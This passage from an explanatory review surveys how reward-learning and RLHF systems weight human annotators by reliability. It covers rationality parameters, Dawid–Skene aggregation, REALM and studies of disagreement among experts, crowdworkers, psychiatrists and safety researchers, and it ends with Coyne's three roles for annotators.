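| One at 90%, ten at 65% | 89.0% | 92.8% |

Adding weaker raters makes the result worse than the best rater's answer if all votes count equally. The right weights prevent this, but four weaker raters still add very little, because they change the result only when all four disagree with the best rater.

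### The same weight in a reward model

When developers train a reward model, the rationality parameter β weights people by reliability. Under the choice rule, the log-odds that a person picks the better of two outputs equal β times the difference in their rewards. A person's weight on any given comparison is therefore proportional to their β.

Liu and colleagues describe reward models that give each annotator their own β. When an annotator prefers output A to output B, training widens the estimated gap between the two, with a force proportional to

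β × (1 − predicted probability of that choice)

At the start of training, when the model predicts 50% for every choice, a label from someone with a β of 3 has three times as much effect on the model as one from someone with a β of 1.

One person's ratings cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, but the answers of several people to the same comparison show the ratio of their β values. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) turns this into an estimation method. If one person picks the better output 90% of the time and another 65%, their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.62, so the first person's β is about 3.5 times as high. More comparisons will not show whether the β values are 2.20 and 0.62 with a reward gap of 1, or 1.10 and 0.31 with a gap of 2.

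This doesn't affect which output scores higher, but it matters when a system has to trade the reward against something else. In chatbot training, for example, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from earlier behaviour.

A β that is reasonable on one reward scale can also be badly wrong on another. In one simulation, Freedman and colleagues treat Covid tests as teachers and give a symptom survey a β of 0.36, an antigen test 1.32 and a PCR test 2.54. With a reward gap of 1, these values would make the tests right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the simulation gives a patient without symptoms a reward of 8 and a patient with a fever 0.5. With that gap of 7.5, even the survey would be right 94% of the time.

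### When a noisier teacher reveals more

Sometimes the best person to ask is not the most reliable one. In another of Freedman and colleagues' simulations, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which types of paper are more relevant. To choose the right conference, it must know how much more relevant one type is than another, because one conference is best if the gap is 3 and a different one is best if the gap is 1.

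| Professor's β | Picks the better type if the gap is 1 | Picks the better type if the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 50.75% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The professor with a β of 50 gives the same answer in both cases, so the system learns which type is better but not by how much. The errors of a professor with a β of 1 show the size of the gap.

Very noisy answers also provide little information about the gap. One answer provides β² × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of picking the better type. For a given gap, this is largest when the teacher is right about 92% of the time. If the gap is 3, one answer from a professor with a β of 1 provides about as much information as 1,800 answers from a professor with a β of 0.01. Freedman and colleagues' example includes professors with β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, but none in the useful range between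 0.01 and 50.

Their method plans several steps ahead to decide when to ask a question and whom to ask, accounting for each teacher's cost. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) describes a simpler approach that considers only the next question. In 20 simulated recommendation problems, Freedman and colleagues' system learned the rewards more accurately when it could choose the teacher than when it got one at random. All the simulated teachers shared one reward and followed the choice rule, so these tests build in the noisy-expert assumption. The system also had access to each teacher's β.

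In a separate test of the estimation method, the researchers simulated teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, then estimated those values. The typical error was about 0.25, small enough to tell these two teachers apart but too large to rank teachers with similar values.

### Accuracy without an answer key

If errors are independent, a designer can estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose three raters are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The first agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, while the other two agree with each other only 58% of the time. Writing *a* for 2*p* − 1, any two raters satisfy

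*a*₁ × *a*₂ = 2 × (share of questions on which they agree) − 1

Three raters give three such equations, enough to find all three accuracies. For the first rater, *a*² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64, so *a* is 0.8 and *p* is 90%. The equations would fit equally well if every rater's rates of right and wrong answers were swapped, so the designer also has to assume that most raters do better than chance.

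The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the classic procedure for larger problems in 1979. It works as follows:

1. It takes the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer.
2. It estimates how accurate each rater is by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. It recalculates the probability of each answer, giving accurate raters more weight.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

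When there are more than two possible labels, the procedure estimates how often each rater gives each label for each correct answer. These estimates can show that a rater tends to mistake neutral comments for toxic ones, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applies a related method to preferences about robot behaviour. It weights annotators by how their answers vary together, assuming that their errors are independent. The researchers simulated 300 crowds of 7, 11 or 15 annotators who mostly erred 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted vote was more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. Weighting helped more when annotators differed more in accuracy.

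A difference of a few points can matter because the robot learns from new labels in every round. In a crowd of 15, the weighted vote was about four points better and also produced better robot behaviour on all three tasks. But these annotators shared one goal and made random errors, so this simulation also builds in the noisy-expert assumption.

### When raters share their errors

Now suppose the two raters who are right 70% of the time always give the same answer because they share a habit, such as judging a physics solution by the wording of the problem. Whenever they disagree with the better rater, they win the majority vote in step 1. Step 2 therefore estimates their accuracy at 100% and the better rater's at 66%. Step 3 leaves the provisional answers unchanged, so the procedure stops.

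The final answers are right 70% of the time, although the better rater alone would be right 90%. As with the physics solutions, a few questions with known answers would expose the habit if it leads to wrong answers on some of them.

The weights can at least show that a group has split. In another simulation, Chhan and colleagues had 11 annotators reward a hopping robot for moving forward and four reward it for jumping high. Early in training, the method gave positive weights to the majority and weights around or below zero to the minority, without any information about their goals. Once the robot had learned to do both, the two groups stopped disagreeing and the method could no longer separate them.

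Identifying a minority of annotators doesn't show why they disagree with the rest. The weights could have looked the same if those four had been experts and the other 11 had shared a mistake.

### Teachers with different specialities

A single weight per person is also too crude when people have specialities. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) is an early study of this in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its β depends on the comparison as well as the person, and its four simulated teachers share one reward and follow the choice rule. Each teacher is the most reliable of the four at judging one kind of behaviour, and becomes less reliable as the behaviour moves away from it.

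The researchers trained a system to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. Averaged over five runs, the final reward for balancing was 396 when a randomly chosen teacher answered each question and 756 when the most reliable teacher for that question did. For walking, the average rose from 259 to 890. The balancing scores varied so much between runs that the improvement could be partly luck, but the walking result is much clearer.

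Some comparisons were hard for every teacher because the two behaviours belonged to different specialities. When the system compared only similar behaviours, the walking reward rose to 950 but the balancing reward fell to 580, possibly because similar behaviours were less informative. When it chose pairs of similar behaviours whose rewards were still uncertain, the rewards were 939 for walking and 794 for balancing.

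The system knew every teacher's reliability on every question in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge would not be possible with real people. Their results show how much a designer could gain from perfect knowledge of reliability if the noisy-expert assumption were true.

One way to learn people's specialities is to track how well their advice turns out. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a platform that asks several doctors to recommend treatments and then observes how the patients do. The paper's method divides patients into groups wherever weighting the doctors separately would have led to better results. It combines the doctors' advice, because following only the best doctor for each group could never do better than that doctor. But the method requires data on outcomes,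 which are often unavailable when annotators rate a chatbot's answers.

Liu and colleagues also consider a single β per person too restrictive. They describe newer methods that let β vary with the type of question or predict it from annotators' backgrounds. This is risky because, as Freedman and colleagues point out, a system whose estimates of β are biased against people of a certain education or culture will ask those people less often and may miss their views.

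### Learning expertise during training

*REALM* learns how expert each annotator is while it trains a language model on their labels, without needing outcomes or known reliabilities. It uses ILEED's formula, with the language model's prediction in place of the optimal policy. Unlike Dawid and Skene's procedure, it works even when each question has only one label, because the model can compare annotators through their answers to similar questions.

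The main test used three datasets labelled by real crowdworkers, who had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, whether they were toxic, and whether film reviews were positive. The researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with a set of reference answers, so skill varied more in these groups than in an ordinary crowd. A fourth dataset, in which trained raters labelled emotions, served as a comparison because those raters were about equally skilled.

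| Correct labels, medium-sized model | *REALM* | All labels equally | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 93.5% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| Toxicity | 73.1% | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% |
| Film reviews | 89.3% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% |
| Emotions | 61.5% | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% |

This is good evidence that skill weighting can help with human labels, which may contain shared errors as well as random ones. The gains over equal pooling ranged from about one to nine points on the three datasets where annotators differed in skill, with no real gain when they were equally skilled. On personal attacks, Dawid and Skene's older procedure achieved most of the improvement. With only one label per comment, where that procedure cannot work, *REALM* scored 92.4%, compared with 84.7% for equal pooling.

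*REALM* can also learn a separate expertise for each annotator on each task. In a simulation with three annotators and three sets of questions, each annotator was right 90% of the time on one set and 10% on the other two. The largest model answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly, compared with 54.9% when all annotators were weighted equally and 64.8% when it was trained on correct labels. *REALM* goes further than Daniels-Koch and Freedman's system by estimating the annotators' reliabilities. The designer still has to specify which task each question belongs to, and the method gives each annotator only one level of expertise per task.

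### Different kinds of simulated error

*REALM* also reports simulations that go beyond random error. In the hardest, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. The researchers varied which wrong answers the annotators gave:

- With uniform errors, every wrong option was equally likely. This builds in the noisy-expert assumption.
- With asymmetric errors, all three annotators favoured the same wrong option.
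- With systematic errors, each annotator always made the same kind of mistake, but a different kind from the others.

With *REALM*, the largest model averaged 62% to 63% under all three error patterns on the three datasets with four or five options. It averaged 54% to 56% with equal pooling and 68% when trained on correct labels. *REALM* therefore does not need errors to be completely random.

The systematic condition is less severe than its name suggests, because the annotators made different mistakes, which did not reinforce each other. The rule for generating mistakes shifted the first annotator's answer by one option, the second's by two and the third's by three. With only two or three options, one of these shifts leads back to the right answer. That probably explains why equal pooling scored 75.6% on a two-option dataset under systematic errors but 26.3% under uniform ones.

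With uniform errors, that two-option dataset, PIQA, is a severe test of shared error, because each question has only one wrong answer and two of the three annotators give it 90% of the time. *REALM*'s formula fits these labels better if the model learns the wrong answers, as with ILEED when three beginners outvoted an expert. The three annotators' average log-likelihoods then add up to −1.34, compared with −1.71 if the model learns the right answers.

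The medium-sized model nevertheless reached 65.7%, close to the 67.7% it achieved with correct labels. This is probably because it knew many of the answers before this training, so the good annotator gained influence before the model could learn the wrong answers. The result depended on how quickly *REALM* updated its estimates of expertise. At three slower settings, accuracy was 39% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A language model that started with the same misconception as the poor annotators would have no correct knowledge to keep it from learning their wrong answers.

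*REALM* also estimates expertise least accurately on two-option questions. On PIQA, it gave the annotator who was right 90% of the time an expertise of only 0.28, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 on datasets with more options. This matters for reward models because their annotators usually choose between two outputs.

### Separate components for different standards

Skill weighting treats disagreement as error, but even real experts disagree, sometimes because they apply different standards. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, built a reward model that makes room for this. It has four components, each of which scores a stretch of a robot's movement in its own way. A router then decides how much each score counts:

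reward = *g*₁*r*₁ + *g*₂*r*₂ + *g*₃*r*₃ + *g*₄*r*₄

The shares *g* add up to 1 and depend on the movement. For a hopping robot, the researchers suggest that one component may have specialised in steadiness and another in forward progress.

With labels from 100 human annotators, robots trained on the four-component reward averaged 84.3 on six locomotion tasks, compared with 77.4 for those trained on an otherwise identical one-component reward. With the same number of comparisons from only ten people, the advantage almost disappeared. This supports the idea that the extra components help with varied judgments, since a larger model that was simply better should have kept its advantage. On five tasks in which a robot arm handled objects, with labels from ten people, the average success rate was 74.6% with four components and 73.4% with one.

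Only one part of the study simulated errors, by reversing some of the human labels at random. The noisy-expert assumption describes this kind of mistake. With 30% of the labels reversed, the four-component model kept 88% of its original score and the single-component model kept 74%.

The router in Yuan and colleagues' model receives the movement but not the identity of the person who judged it. The model would therefore give each omelette a single score, however many components it had, and could not learn that some annotators want their omelettes soft and others want them browned. Mixture models of demonstrations track which person gave which demonstration, but this model can only apply different standards to different kinds of movement.

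Like chess ratings, their tests measured performance at a known task, such as running or opening a drawer, not whether the learned reward reflected what each annotator wanted.

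## Professional experts and crowdworkers rating AI answers

Simulated annotators share a goal because researchers build them that way. When real people disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better, some may have made a mistake, or they may want different things from a chatbot. Weighting annotators by skill can help correct mistakes, but if people want different things, it only replaces some people's preferences with others'. Studies of real annotators suggest that many disagreements arise because people want different things, even when they are professionals in the same field.

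### Two experts and two crowdworkers

MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. For each comparison, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts chose the answer they preferred and said whether the preference was clear or slight. They also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used the dataset to train reward models, the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. A degree is a credential, so MultiPref does not show how well people with measured skill would judge the same answers.

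*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons. Jha does not give the same figure for crowdworkers, but the paper's other figures imply that the two crowdworkers agreed with each other on about 55% of the comparisons where the experts agreed.

Jha compared the groups using only the comparisons on which each group was unanimous. Jha also analysed MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, where the two groups were the researchers who created it and experts they recruited.

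| | MultiPref | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Experts and crowdworkers | Creators and recruited experts |
| Comparisons with both groups unanimous | 2,885 | 246 |
| Groups gave different verdicts | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Groups chose opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.5% |

In the remaining cases of different verdicts, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie.

These figures could arise even if experts and crowdworkers had the same standards. Suppose four annotators of the same kind each pick the better answer 82% of the time, with independent errors and no ties. If they are split into two pairs, both pairs will be unanimous on about half the comparisons, and they will choose opposite winners on 9% of those. A better test would compare two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs disagreed as often as the original groups, the experts' degrees would explain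 little of the disagreement. The MT-Bench result also suggests this, because two groups of specialists chose opposite winners about as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

Jha's test of AI judges gives better evidence of a real difference. Three open language models judged a sample of the same comparisons, and all agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this to noise in the labels but withdrew the explanation because the difference was smallest for the most consistent judges. The models may instead have agreed more with the crowdworkers because developers had trained them mostly on crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha did not test this.

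The six models ranked in the same order under the experts' labels as under the crowdworkers' labels. Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of quality, there would be an 86% chance that at least one model's rank differed between the two sets of labels.

Jha expects reward models to be more sensitive to the choice of group because they learn from individual labels, but did not train any. But only a systematic difference between the groups would have much effect, because random differences would largely cancel out. For its own reward models, *ResponseRank* picked one of the four labels at random for each comparison, which treats experts' and crowdworkers' labels equally.

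### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness. Not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of all MultiPref comparisons and 24% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons.

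The researchers then read small samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
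| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. A graduate degree probably wouldn't help anyone decide which answer is better. If a designer gave experts three times the usual weight on such questions, the reward model would mainly learn what answer length experts prefer.

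Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites this work as evidence that less than a quarter of disagreements are pure annotation error, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. But the last category in the table covers errors in the chatbot's answers. Missing a false statement is a mistake, but noticing it and considering it minor may not be. Expert knowledge should help most with this category, which appeared in only about a seventh of the MultiPref disagreements.

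Preferences about style can be mistaken too. An annotator may prefer a longer answer because they wrongly believe it will be more useful, just as the word-game players overrated advice with more suggestions. The researchers assigned the causes themselves, and they could not tell from a difference in length whether an annotator likes long answers or overestimates how useful they are.

### A reward with a spread

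A standard reward model gives each answer one score, so it can't distinguish a comparison where people are indifferent from one that divides them sharply. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict both an average reward and a spread for each answer. The gap between two answers' rewards then also has an average and a spread, from which the model predicts how people will label the comparison. A gap of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear preference.

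Suppose annotators compare a recipe for a soft omelette with one for a browned omelette, and the average gap is zero. The table shows the labels this model would predict for two different standard deviations of the gap.

| Spread of the gap | Clearly soft | Slightly soft | Tie | Slightly browned | Clearly browned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 23% | 17% | 20% | 17% | 23% |

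A standard reward model would predict an even chance in both rows. The chatbot can give either recipe in the first row, but in the second it should probably ask the user which kind of omelette they want.

On MultiPref, the new model and a standard reward model each picked the preferred answer about 66% of the time. Given one comparison that divided annotators and one on which they agreed, the new model correctly identified the divisive one 61.5% of the time. The standard model did so 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Even the new model is only moderately good at this, and its spread does not show why people disagree, because careless labels and different tastes would both widen it.

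### Three psychiatrists

If raters disagreed mainly because they differed in skill, highly trained people in one profession should agree fairly well. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three certified psychiatrists. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 replies from four language models. After a 90-minute training session with practice ratings, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and potential harm.

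The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than from differences between raters or random error. Researchers usually call a value below 0.40 poor. The eight factors had values from 0.087 to 0.295, and all factors together had a value of 0.269.

Averaging more raters makes scores more stable. If one rater's scores have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar raters has a reliability of

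*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three psychiatrists this gives 0.525 overall. It would take nine to reach 0.75, which researchers usually call excellent. It would take 32 for boundaries, the factor with the least agreement, which covered how clearly a reply explained the limits of what a chatbot can do.

The psychiatrists disagreed about boundaries because they had different standards. In interviews afterwards, one reported giving a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. This psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help and not present itself as therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8.

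Jafari and colleagues found similar differences in what the psychiatrists valued overall. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong for another. The researchers argue that all three approaches are legitimate, and that an average of their scores may represent nobody's judgment. Adding psychiatrists would make the average more stable but would not solve this problem.

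Some of the disagreement would matter less if a reward model were trained on comparisons. The intraclass correlation the researchers used counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, even if two raters rank the replies in the same order. A psychiatrist who scores everything one point lower than a colleague will still prefer the same reply in any pair. But a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries would call most comparisons on that factor a tie, and a reward model would learn little from those comparisons.

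The raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about those on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The gap was only about 0.14 points on the five-point scale, but expert labels were least consistent on some of the most dangerous questions. The study shows that such disagreement exists, but three raters are too few to establish how common each approach is among psychiatrists.

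### Safety researchers judging proposals

AI safety researchers also disagree about what makes a good research proposal. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten of them, with six months to four years of experience, to score 135 proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and could revise them. The study measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

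| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 comparisons in the final test | 77% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall, although agreement was higher among those who felt strongly confident afterwards. The final test used only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, so the 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases. It is also an estimate, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals and Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. On the 50 comparisons where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best AI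 model matched the labels 60% of the time.

If every comparison had a right answer and the researchers' errors were independent, 77% agreement would mean that each researcher was right 87% of the time, and 53% agreement would mean 62%. But agreement can also rise because researchers share a mistaken fashion, or fall because they care about different risks, without any change in accuracy. Transcripts of the discussions show real disagreements about whether a technique would work, as well as simpler problems, such as someone misreading a proposal.

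### When there is skill to weight

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment and Klein for studying skilled decisions by people such as firefighters. They agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and if they get enough practice, with timely and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

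The psychologist James Shanteau had reached a similar conclusion in 1992 after reviewing research on many professions. Astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters tended to perform well, but clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges and parole officers tended to perform poorly. The first group mostly judges stable things and gets useful feedback, while the second has to predict human behaviour and often never learns how a case turned out.

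Many judgments about AI answers fail at least one of these conditions.

| What the annotator judges | Is there a stable pattern to learn? | When does the annotator find out? |
|---|---|---|
| A chess move | Yes | During the game |
| Whether computer code works | Yes | When someone runs it |
| A safety research proposal | Perhaps | Months later, if anyone does the research |
| A reply to an imaginary person in crisis | Perhaps | Never |
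| Whether a chatbot should sound formal | Not one that holds for everyone | Never |

The psychiatrists could not have received feedback on their ratings, because the users did not exist. Even with real patients, feedback is slow and incomplete. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance.

A psychiatrist may know very well which drugs are dangerous together, because researchers have tested this and published the results, but still be unable to predict which of two replies will persuade someone to seek help. A designer should therefore assess raters' skill separately for each kind of judgment. Weighting raters by the log-odds that they are correct requires an estimate of their accuracy, and many of these judgments have no outcome from which to calculate one.

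A designer could sometimes create the missing feedback. For example, researchers could test whether people are more likely to contact a doctor after reading one kind of reply than another, then check which psychiatrists had predicted the result. This would show which of them can predict a reply's effect, but not how much empathy is worth compared with a clear warning.

### Three roles for an annotator

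Even when an annotator has real skill, it may not give them the right to decide what a chatbot should aim for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three reasons for using someone's judgment:

- **Extension.** The annotator stands in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. If the designers disagree with a label, they can simply change it.
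- **Evidence.** The annotator provides information about something the designers want to know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.
- **Authority.** The annotator has some right to decide, as a member of a group that represents the public. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Its decision counts because of who made it, even if the designers would have chosen differently.

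The same disagreement calls for a different response in each case.

| Role | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misunderstood the designers | Majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Someone is wrong | Majority vote may be enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | The community is divided | Keep the proportions |
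| Authority | A random, representative sample | People want different things | A fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Weighting raters by skill is most appropriate when their ratings are used as evidence about facts. When ratings are used to extend the designers' judgments to new cases, the relevant skill is predicting what the designers would say. If the raters are a representative sample, giving extra weight to people with degrees would defeat the purpose of choosing them at random.

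Developers have used more than one of these approaches. OpenAI's approach was extension. According to Coyne, its researchers said in 2022 that they were training a model on their own preferences, and they preferred to hire annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence.

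Problems arise when a developer gives raters incompatible roles. A company might recruit a representative group, remove the members who often disagree with its staff and then say that the public chose the chatbot's behaviour. Coyne warns that this could make the company appear less responsible for harm than it is. Vague instructions cause a related problem. If annotators are asked only which answer is more harmful, some may apply company policy, some their own views and others what they think most people believe. A reward model trained on their labels will mix answers to three different questions.

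### The case for experts and the case for users

Experts have a strong claim to influence when people would defer to them if they understood the situation. Someone who asks a chatbot about medication wants a safe dose, but may prefer a confident answer with the wrong dose because they cannot see the mistake. Counting that preference as much as an expert's would work against the person's own goal. Likewise, the beginners who take their omelettes off the flame too late want soft omelettes, and a chef who corrects the timing helps them make them. A user in crisis may like a reply that makes their situation worse, and a psychiatrist may recognise the danger.

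This argument supports giving experts influence over how to reach a goal and over judgments about which goals people would have if they knew more. It does not support letting experts impose their own preferences, such as chefs deciding that everyone should eat soft omelettes. Experts' abstract instructions can describe a goal in terms that apply to new situations, but someone still has to choose the goal.

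Ordinary users have a strong claim to rate AI answers because they live with the results. They know more than an expert about what they want and often about what they can manage. Coyne notes that people exposed to a harm may foresee it when outsiders cannot, which is a reason to include many kinds of people even when the question is factual. Experts may also present their values as technical knowledge without noticing. The psychiatrists all had relevant training but still disagreed about whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is not a professional. Choosing one of them as the expert would have settled this question of values in favor of that person's view.

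These arguments conflict less if the designer asks separate questions. Coyne recommends using evidence to judge factual accuracy and offensiveness, authority for politically controversial questions, and usually extension for style, where the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. MultiPref's separate labels would allow part of this, since a designer could use experts' labels for truthfulness and a representative group's labels for other qualities, though MultiPref's own crowdworkers may not be representative.

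The recommendation about style is less convincing, since style was behind many of the disagreements in MultiPref. Following it would let a company's taste settle many questions on which users differ, often unnecessarily, because a chatbot can write a long answer for one person and a short one for another. Someone also has to decide how to weigh accuracy against warmth when the separate scores conflict. Coyne acknowledges this problem and says that designers can ask here, too, whether the decision calls for extension, evidence or authority.

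### Keeping every rating

Even when a group represents the public, the designer still has to turn its ratings into training data. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers about gender-related topics on a five-point scale. People rated the same answer differently in about 85% of cases. The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven language models and measured how much less toxic the models' answers became.

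| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with complete agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. But averaging did about as well, even though, like majority voting, it replaces several opinions with one number. Averaging may do better than majority voting because it takes account of how strongly people felt. If three people rate an answer's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority vote is 2, which ignores the third rating, while the average is 3.

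The amount of data probably mattered too. Requiring complete agreement discarded about 85% of the answers, so the poor result doesn't show that agreed labels are worse than disputed ones.

The study compared ways of combining ordinary people's ratings, so it cannot show whether experts' ratings would have worked better. It also measured success using toxicity scores from another language model, GPT-4o mini, which matched human experts' 85% of the time. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's. A lower toxicity score shows that training moved the models in the intended direction, but someone still has to decide how much less toxic they should be.
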